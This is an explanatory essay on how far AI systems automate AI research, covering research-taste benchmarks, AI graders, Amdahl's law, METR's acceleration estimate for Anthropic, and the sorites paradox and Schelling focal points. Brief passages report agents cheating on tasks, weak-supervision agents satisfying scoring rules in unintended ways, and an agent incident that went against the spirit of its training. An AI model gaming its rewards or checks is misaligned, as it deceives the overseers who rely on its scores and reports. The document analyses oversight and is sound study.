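People often doubt that AI systems can have new research ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. The same was true of the human experts, who mostly combined known techniques and in 8% of cases modified one. A lack of invention therefore does not distinguish models from experts on tasks of this size, perhaps because 40 hours of computation is too little for either to invent much.

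TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it cannot show whether the model would have picked one worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this, with a separate benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. A model must pick the better proposal in each pair, and its answer counts as correct if it agrees with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, while Baig and colleagues put human researchers at 77%. Most models, including some that lead on other tests, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

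The size of people's lead over the models on this task is debatable. Their agreement was an estimated 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs and rose afterwards. Baig and colleagues then kept only judgements made with strong confidence and proposals whose scores were well apart. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the models could not discuss and revise their answers, and a reply accepted the point but defended the method. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so the models may lack judgement that researchers have, or the researchers may have talked each other into sharing an opinion.

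### Models that grade other models

AI systems did much of the judging in these studies. A Claude model compared the next steps, and another model classified the TasteVal submissions by originality. An agent based on Opus 5.5 audited the TasteVal attempts for cheating, including those by Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn checked each of its accusations, which protects against false alarms but not against cheating that the auditor missed. OpenAI likewise uses an agent to determine whether its researchers' agents succeeded. Outsiders who want to know how good AI judgement is must therefore rely partly on AI judges.

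The companies use AI judges for several jobs, the simplest of which is grading answers. A short program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem but not a summary or a piece of advice, so developers give a second model the question, the answer and a description of what a good answer contains, and ask it for a grade.

The mark can then become a reward in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which DeepSeek used for R1. Companies use this to train how models behave as well as what they can do. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that an evaluator, "usually" an AI, checks whether a model's actions fit a written specification or constitution. Constitutional AI was an early version of this, and it has since become a core part of how companies make assistants.

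Models also write tests, as DeepSeek's agent did for its training environments. They read agents' transcripts, because a single agent can produce more text in a day than a person would want to read in a week. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic estimates from past records that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

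A model that grades its successor sets the standard by which the successor is judged. Code written by an AI agent can be checked independently of the agent, because faulty code crashes, fails its tests or draws user complaints, and an engineer can then repair it. Suppose a grader slightly prefers confident answers to accurate ones and gives a few confident mistakes high marks. Training reinforces whatever the grader rewards, so the new model makes more of these mistakes and scores still higher. A small fault in the grader can thus become a large one in the model, and engineers may not notice because the scores they are watching go up. If the new model later grades the next one, it may pass the preference on.

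The weak-supervision agents showed how easily this can happen by satisfying the scoring rule in ways its designers never intended. Graders can also miss whole kinds of situation. Pachocki calls the method effective on average but brittle, because it depends on how many situations the training covered. His example is a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took actions that went against the spirit of what training had taught them elsewhere.

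The case for AI graders is nevertheless strong, because a company without them would probably leave most of its agents' work unread. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents that write code widen this gap by producing more for people to check, but agents can also narrow it by doing some of the checking. They have two advantages over human supervisors. They leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with employees.

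But someone has to check whether the grader is accurate. People can grade a sample of answers by hand and compare, as long as they can recognise a good answer. Once the new model's work is too difficult for them, they are in the position of the weak teacher, as is an older model that grades a more capable successor. The agents in Anthropic's project were therefore researching how to hand grading over to AI safely. Anthropic hopes to use such methods to train agents to evaluate research that has no clear scoring rule. If that works, people would hand over part of the judgement they kept in the project, where they decided what counted as success.

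### What people still do at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When it sorted what agents write into Epoch AI's six phases, planning still made up a minimal share in August, which fits this description.

That share would be small even if agents had considerable influence on plans, because OpenAI counts tokens and a decision takes very few of them. An agent may write thousands of lines of code and then recommend in one sentence that the team drop the project. The people Owen interviewed also spent little time on planning. The breakdown also doesn't show how often a researcher approves an agent's suggestion without much thought, which leaves most of the choice to the agent even though the person formally decides.

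People intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the success rate on these tasks partly reflects human help. Agents also needed more steering on more complex tasks. The count of interventions doesn't distinguish a correction that rescued the work from a brief answer to a question. It also covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, and these are probably clearer than most.

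OpenAI announced at the same time that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The name fits the evidence fairly well, since someone else chooses an intern's problem and interprets the result.

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, came to a similar view of Anthropic after examining internal data and interviewing staff there between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of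 the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't check that evidence themselves.

Newer models also fall short in ordinary research work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. Because Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, these tasks resemble the analysis and writing in AI research more than the training of models.

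## How much faster research goes, and whether there was a jump

Anthropic estimates that Claude did two to three days' work in about two hours when it fixed the crashing training jobs. That is a large gain on one task, but the next model didn't necessarily arrive much sooner, because developing a model also requires people to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and argue about the results.

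### Why a faster task is not faster research

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program becomes when engineers speed up only part of it. His rule, Amdahl's law, applies equally well to a research project:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does half of it 100 times as fast. The automated half then takes 30 minutes and the other half still takes 50 hours, so the whole project takes 50.5 hours and goes about twice as fast.

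| Share automated (*f*) | Speed-up if *s* = 10 | Speed-up if *s* = 100 | Limit if AI needed no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Suppose a laboratory hands another 1% of its original work to AI every month, and AI does each part a hundred times as fast as people did. After 50 months, research goes about twice as fast, and someone who had watched only until then would reasonably conclude that automation does little. Research is almost five times as fast after 80 months, about 17 times after 95, and about 50 times after 99. The later handovers speed up research more because each removes a larger share of the remaining work. In a project that originally took 100 hours, cutting the human work from 50 hours to 49 shortens the project by 2%, while cutting it from two hours to one shortens it by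 a third.

The steep rise at the end happens only if AI is very fast and nearly all the work is automated. If AI works only ten times as fast as people, automating 99% of the project makes it 9.2 times as fast.

Some forecasts rely heavily on the steep part. According to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.03 to 1.3 at the time. They expected that factor to reach 5 with an AI that codes better than any human, 25 with an AI that is also a better researcher, and 250 with a superintelligent one. If Amdahl's law holds, AI must take over at least 80% of the work for a speed-up of 5, 96% for 25, and 99.6% for 250.

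The law assumes that the parts of a project follow one another, that people do the remaining parts at their old pace, and that the project stays the same. Real research can speed up less than the law predicts, because people have to check and correct what AI produces. Training time can also limit the speedup. If training runs take up half the calendar time of a project, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed, unless they found a way to learn as much from smaller runs. But the assumption that the project stays the same makes the law underestimate the speedup, because researchers who can get code with almost no effort may start trying ideas that they used to skip.

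### What eight times the code implies

In July 2026 Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this change in behaviour to estimate the researcher speed-up at Anthropic, meaning how many times faster its researchers would have to do everything, from thinking to typing, to get as much done without AI. He started from the company's figure that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before.

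Kwa's simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard one in economics. Research output is code^β × other work^(1−β), where β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. He sets β at one half, roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Amdahl's law would allow at most a twofold speedup in this case, since half the work gets no faster. That law applies when research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, whereas in the Cobb-Douglas model a researcher can use extra code to make up for a shortage of other work, for instance by running three quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

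Kwa therefore also tried a more general function, in which output is [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ measures how easily code can replace other work. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, and researchers who use their time well would never produce more than twice as much code, because any more would be useless. At σ = 1 the function is Cobb-Douglas.

The researcher speed-up depends very little on σ. If σ is 0.5, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers who get faster at coding spend the saved time elsewhere. Code output then rises eightfold only if they code about 23 times as fast while spending just 17% of their time on it, which gives a researcher speed-up of 2.75. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of their time coding and need to be only 4.8 times as fast at it, which gives a speed-up of 2.91. An eightfold rise is consistent with code being very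 quick to write or very useful, but not with both.

The result is much more sensitive to β. If coding took up 30% of researchers' time before AI, the simple formula gives 1.9, and if it took up 70%, it gives 4.3. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β but fixes it at one half throughout.

The argument also assumes that researchers don't produce code they hardly need. Anyone convinced that good ideas are the bottleneck in research could instead conclude from the eightfold increase that much of the new code is surplus. Kwa gives examples of such code from METR, including a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for the sake of one check. He also notes that writing code with agents is fun, which may lead people to do more of it than their research requires.

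AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. At Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold increase in output per person would really be 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, this lowers the researcher speed-up from 2.33–2.66 times to 1.84–2.08 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Output per person went from 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters, but AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models did not seem much wordier.

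Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate can fall below 2 without extreme assumptions. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after trimming is nearly worthless, useful code has risen 2.7-fold and the simple formula gives 1.6. Kwa also notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

Even a correct figure for how much faster researchers work would not measure how much faster AI progresses, because research also uses computation. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If computation stays the same, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take researchers who work 3.5 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's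 statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its overall progress.

### What people say about their own speed

The most direct way to find out how much AI helps researchers is to ask them. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI as without. In an earlier Anthropic system card (the safety document a company publishes with a model), excerpted by the LessWrong user wunan, heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x.

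Outsiders were sceptical of both surveys. wunan did not believe the earlier numbers. In response to the March survey, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it, and asked Anthropic to say outright if it did not consider the survey very meaningful. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report that Anthropic published in February, thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how badly people answer questions like these.

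METR (2025) ran a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools, in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and could use AI on some tasks but not on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. Models have changed so much since then that the trial is out of date as a measurement of AI, but it still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up, as well as by how much.

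METR tried to repeat the trial, which had been the best check on self-reports, and found that newer models did speed developers up materially. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the method has become unreliable. Some developers didn't want to work without AI, so they refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The results from the remaining tasks therefore understate the gain. Many developers also run several agents on different tasks at once, so the time from the start of a task to its end no longer measures the work that went into it.

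People's answers also depend on how they interpret the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. A survey that doesn't separate these two measures will get a mixture of both. For example, a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in ten minutes may have done several days' work by the second measure but almost none by the first, if without AI they would have just looked at the numbers in a table.

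### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 instead measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

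Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the important restriction to well-specified tasks from its summary line.

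The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different but overlapping sets of tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, the analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

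METR found that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as assuming a different distribution of task difficulty, give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR thought that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

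The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise was catching up and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its own scores the better guide. Brinsa also mentions a relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

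METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this.

These figures give a rough speed-up factor, which is the present rate of progress divided by the rate there would be without AI. If progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, and the speed-up factor is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The true factor may be somewhat higher, because this calculation ignores the help AI gave before October 2025. The result combines a guess with an estimate, so it is too uncertain to justify a second decimal place.

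METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Halfway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

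Anthropic could remove evidence, but METR kept control of its conclusions. It is hard to say whether Anthropic would have preferred the estimate to be too high or too low, because it was about to sell shares and would gain by looking fast, but its safety policy has a threshold at a doubling, which gave it a reason to look slower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. The case for some acceleration is therefore fairly good, but the case for a figure of 2 rather than 1.4 depends largely on trusting METR.

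METR also came across informal Slack polls in which employees, voting with emoji, said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated this much larger figure as very loose evidence. It need not contradict a doubling, because by Amdahl's law, making half of a project twelve times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.85 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that research labour must speed up close to 12 times for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more computation and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. If only the search for methods speeds up, it has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty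 about AI's share. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes ever more effort. Cotra puts the labour speedup required at present at about 10 times.

She notes that this is close to the employees' figure of twelve, but both numbers are too imprecise for the agreement to mean much. Her model also differs greatly from Kwa's in how it converts researcher speed-up into overall progress. A researcher speed-up of 2.83, which makes research 1.77 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast under hers. Even if everyone agreed on how much faster Anthropic's researchers work, they could still disagree on whether this explains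 a doubling.

### A step or a steeper slope

Research progress can speed up through a single jump, after which it continues at its old pace from a higher level, or through a lasting increase in the pace itself. A jump might come from a one-time event, such as training an unusually large model. If AI were steadily taking over research, we would expect a lasting increase in pace.

Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule this out. They cover the period after Mythos and follow a steeper trend, and adding the recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Brinsa, METR likewise found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

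Part of what looks like a jump to the public comes from the timing of releases, because the progress made between them appears all at once. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which is closer to when the progress happened.

The internal data don't show that anything specific happened in October 2025. Fitting two straight lines produces a sharp bend even if the real slope rose gradually over a year, and with so few models, a gradual curve would look much the same as a sharp bend. METR believes the causes changed from a mixture in late 2025 to mostly AI a year later. That fits a gradual handover better than a single event, though it is only a belief.

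A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even though neither company's growth did. An index that follows the best model from any company could accelerate in the same way when a fast-improving company takes the lead, though Anthropic's own index doesn't have this problem.

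There had also been an earlier apparent acceleration. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It attributes the change to companies using more computation for reinforcement learning, and expected growth to slow once this made up a sizable fraction of the computation they used. If that is right, companies had already sped up growth once by deciding to train models differently.

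A deeper problem is that the shape of any such curve depends on how ability is scored. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which every step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Suppose four successive models score 10, 20, 30 and 40, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, which looks like acceleration, although the models and their order are the same. Without a reason to prefer one scale, the data can show which model is better but not whether improvement is speeding up.

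METR's result moved so much when it changed its assumption about the difficulty of tasks because that assumption sets the scale. Time horizons are measured in hours, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon of a model that improved at a constant rate would grow quickly over the first range and then appear to slow down. Outside the range of two to thirty minutes, equal multiples of time are nearly equal steps in difficulty, so the effect can't explain a speed-up among models whose horizons were already several hours long.

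Part of the problem can be measured on a better scale. When researchers improve a training method, they can measure how much less computation it needs to reach the same result, and halving the computation means the same thing at every level. These estimates would be the natural way to settle whether research has sped up, but they are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### Noticing the change while it happens

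In November 2026 METR dated the start of the acceleration to October 2025. Between those dates, the best available measurements could not settle whether progress was accelerating. In February 2026 Sky News' *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that progress could just as easily be slowing down as speeding up, though Becker, an expert it interviewed, insisted that progress was accelerating. In April Anthropic put AI's contribution well short of a doubling. By September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

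The measurements were poor partly because the tests had become too easy. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. In January, Cotra expected the best time horizon to rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already estimated at roughly 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model might hardly have improved on its predecessor, or it might have reached almost three times her year-end forecast. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would need.

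In November METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are outgrowing tests faster, yet new tests take more time to produce because longer tasks take METR longer to build and people longer to complete, and an expert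 has to read any answer that a program can't check.

Success on tests may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from index scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected, because the inferred figures are extrapolations and real assignments are messier than test tasks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. An index could therefore rise quickly while the work that produces the next model speeds up far less. METR also acknowledges that the link between its benchmark results and wider ability is uncertain.

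Coding scores could also understate a speedup. By Amdahl's law, once most of the work is automated, the speed of research depends on the small part that people still do. At OpenAI that part includes setting priorities and judging results, which automatic tests cover worst. If models became good at these tasks, a laboratory's research could become several times faster within a few months while its models' coding scores, already near the maximum, barely moved.

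## What the lack of a sharp boundary does and does not show

Nobody has identified an event that started the acceleration at Anthropic, and nobody can name the day on which a company's research stopped being assisted and became automated. It doesn't follow that assisted and automated research are the same, or that drawing a line between them is pointless. Philosophers have studied this kind of inference since antiquity, mostly using heaps of grain as the example.

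### The heap and the laboratory

One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. So two grains don't make a heap, neither do three, and repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and its name to *soros*, the Greek word for heap.

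The paradox needs a series of cases in which neighbours barely differ, while a word clearly applies at one end and clearly doesn't at the other. Epoch AI's sixty tasks, with five steps each, supply such a series for the word "automated":

1. A laboratory where people do everything is not automated.
2. Handing over one more task never turns a laboratory that is not automated into one that is.
3. So no laboratory is ever automated.

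After three hundred handovers, the conclusion applies to a laboratory where AI systems choose the questions, train the models and publish the results with no people in the building.

The same reasoning works in reverse. If a laboratory with no people is automated, and giving one task back to a person never changes that, then a laboratory where people do everything is automated too. Anyone who uses the forward argument to show that laboratories never become automated has to explain why the reverse argument doesn't show that they were automated long ago.

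The second premise is also weaker for laboratories than for heaps because handovers, unlike grains, are not interchangeable. By Amdahl's law, a late handover can speed up research far more than an early one. Handovers also have no single natural order. Two laboratories may each have made 150 of them, with one handing over all its coding and none of its choices, and the other a little of everything. It is unclear which is more automated, just as it may be unclear which of two reddish patches is redder if they differ in both hue and brightness.

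### Where the argument breaks

Even if every handover were as small as a grain, the argument would fail. Philosophers disagree about exactly how.

Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. On his view, one handover, perhaps the 187th, turns a laboratory that is not automated into one that is, and the second premise is false there. The boundary depends on how people use the word "automated", in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Someone who drew the line at the 187th handover would be right only by luck, because they couldn't tell that case from its neighbours. Supporters of this view admit that it is hard to believe, but it lets them keep ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false.

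In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Kit Fine argues that the meaning of a vague word leaves its boundary open. A vague sentence is neither true nor false if some acceptable ways of making it precise would make it true and others would make it false. One acceptable way to make "automated" precise is to require that AI do more than half of the work, and another is to require that the results not need a person's approval. These versions put the boundary at different handovers, but on every version some handover makes the difference. The second premise denies this, so it is false. Yet no particular handover makes the difference on every version, which has the strange consequence that "some handover makes the difference" is true without being true of any particular handover.

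Dorothy Edgington uses degrees of truth. If "this laboratory is not automated" starts out completely true and loses 1/300 of its truth with each handover, the claim that a given handover makes no difference is almost completely true, falling short by only 1/300. Edgington accepts the argument as valid, but the shortfalls of a valid argument's premises can add up in its conclusion. Three hundred shortfalls of 1/300 make 1, so the conclusion can be completely false. Similarly, each ticket in a raffle with three hundred tickets and one prize will almost certainly lose, but it doesn't follow that they all will. Critics ask what a degree of truth is and where the numbers come from.

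According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, the mathematician Émile Borel thought in 1907 that questions about heaps were badly put if they required a yes or no answer. He proposed a smooth curve of people's judgements instead. Epoch AI's ratings from 0 to 5 similarly treat automation as a matter of degree.

All these accounts deny that the claim "no handover ever makes a difference" is completely true of all three hundred handovers. But the difference they describe is in whether the word "automated" applies. Even Williamson's hidden boundary would move if people began to use the word differently, and nothing in the laboratory would have to change at that point. A natural line, by contrast, is a place where the process itself changes. The paradox cannot show whether such a line exists.

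### What remains without a sharp boundary

Two cases can be clearly different even when there are borderline cases between them. Edgington gives the example of a dieter who doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make to his weight. After a thousand chocolates he can't name the one that made him fat, but his trousers no longer fit. In the same way, Anthropic in 2021, when people typed the code, clearly differs from a company whose model trains its successor unaided. OpenAI's "automated research intern" lies in between, and people can argue about whether to call it automation while agreeing on the clear cases. But the clear cases don't show when to start worrying. Philosophers would add that the borderline region has no sharp edges either, so people may also disagree about which cases are clear.

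A gradual cause can also have an abrupt effect. If a cook heats a litre of water from 20°C at sea level, each unit of heat raises its temperature by about the same amount until it reaches 100°C. Further heat then turns the water into steam without making it hotter. The claim "one more degree never makes water boil" holds up to 99°C but fails at the next degree, as anyone can check with a thermometer. The change is sharp but not quick, because boiling the litre away takes more than six times as much heat as bringing it to the boil.

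But gradual causes often have gradual effects. Glass, for example, has no definite melting point and softens gradually as it gets hotter. We can't tell from a steady rise in heat alone whether a material will melt suddenly, as ice does, or soften gradually, as glass does. Likewise, a steady series of handovers could change AI research either suddenly or gradually.

A line can be useful even if it could have been drawn in a slightly different place. Where the speed limit is 50 km/h, a car going 51 needs only about 4% more distance to brake than one going 50. At 100 km/h it needs four times as much, and a limit somewhere in between saves drivers and police from arguing about what speed is safe in each case. Britain lowered its age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970, and Japan from 20 to 18 in 2022, but both kept a fixed age. Some 17-year-olds are more mature than some 19-year-olds, and a test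 of maturity would treat them more fairly, but someone would have to design it, administer it and hear the appeals.

These lines work partly because birthdays and speeds are easy to check and the state enforces the rules. There is no similarly easy way to measure how automated AI research is. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could make only a rough estimate of how fast the company's models were improving. An arbitrary line would therefore be harder to apply than a speed limit, even if everyone agreed on where to draw it.

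### Why not one step further?

The best argument against such a line is that the line itself gives nobody a reason to stop there. If the 150th handover was acceptable, and the 151st differs from it no more than the 150th did from the 149th, a company that wants to continue can ask why it should stop at 150. Drivers have a reason to obey a speed limit, even if the exact number is arbitrary, because they can be fined for breaking it. Rival companies or countries with no authority above them need some other reason to stop.

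In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains why some lines hold in these conditions. He begins with people who want to coordinate but can't communicate. He told an informal sample of people that they had to meet someone in New York, without telling them where or when. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Any other place would have worked as well if both people had chosen it, but Grand Central was the place each could expect the other to expect. Schelling calls such an option a focal point.

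Focal points also matter when the parties' interests conflict. Schelling asked people to imagine commanding one of two opposing forces and choosing a line to occupy. The forces would fight unless both commanders chose the same line. In each role, more than half drew the line exactly along a river, while those who ignored the river almost all drew different lines. A retreating army can make a stand at a river because both sides can see why it would stop there. Similarly, a negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can hold out at 50, but one who comes down to 49 will seem to be still giving ground. The only defence of a focal point may be "If not here, where?", but even that defence is unavailable for a point chosen from a smooth range.

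Schelling thought this was why the rule against poison gas in the Second World War was no gas at all. Under a rule allowing "some gas", the enemies would have had no way to agree on how much, where and against whom. *Thomas Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the point to a person trying to work who decides to watch "some" television and ends up watching an entire season. In the writer's experience, the two most stable agreements with oneself are none and unlimited.

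Schelling's treatment of nuclear weapons suggests that a line can hold without marking a natural break, so long as everyone sees it and knows that the others do. By the time he wrote, armies had nuclear weapons small enough to use much like artillery, so the physical difference between nuclear and conventional weapons no longer gave much reason for a separate rule. The limit rested on a tradition of not using nuclear weapons, and on each side's belief that the other recognised that tradition. He also thought that the first use might destroy the tradition for good.

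Someone can also make a point conspicuous on purpose. In another of Schelling's problems, one person has lost $16 and another has found it, and they keep the money only if their separate written claims add up to no more than $16. A respected mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, then leaves. All fifteen people who tried the problem, eight as the owner and seven as the finder, followed the suggestion, although nothing had made that split stand out before the mediator named it.

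This weakens the objection to arbitrary lines in AI research but doesn't remove it. A rule of "no AI" would have been as simple as "no gas", but AI companies have been using AI in their research for years. Any limit that allowed partial automation would resemble "some gas" unless it fell at a conspicuous point or someone with enough standing made it conspicuous. Schelling's players gained only if their choices matched, whereas a company that expects to gain by going further than its rivals has less reason to accept a mediator's number.

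### When one step leads to the next

The question "why not one step further?" often starts a slippery-slope argument, in which someone opposes a harmless first step because of where it may lead. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law review article on such arguments, cites Douglas Walton, who divides them into four types. The two that matter most here are the sorites argument, which relies on the lack of a sharp boundary, and the causal argument, which relies on one event bringing about another.

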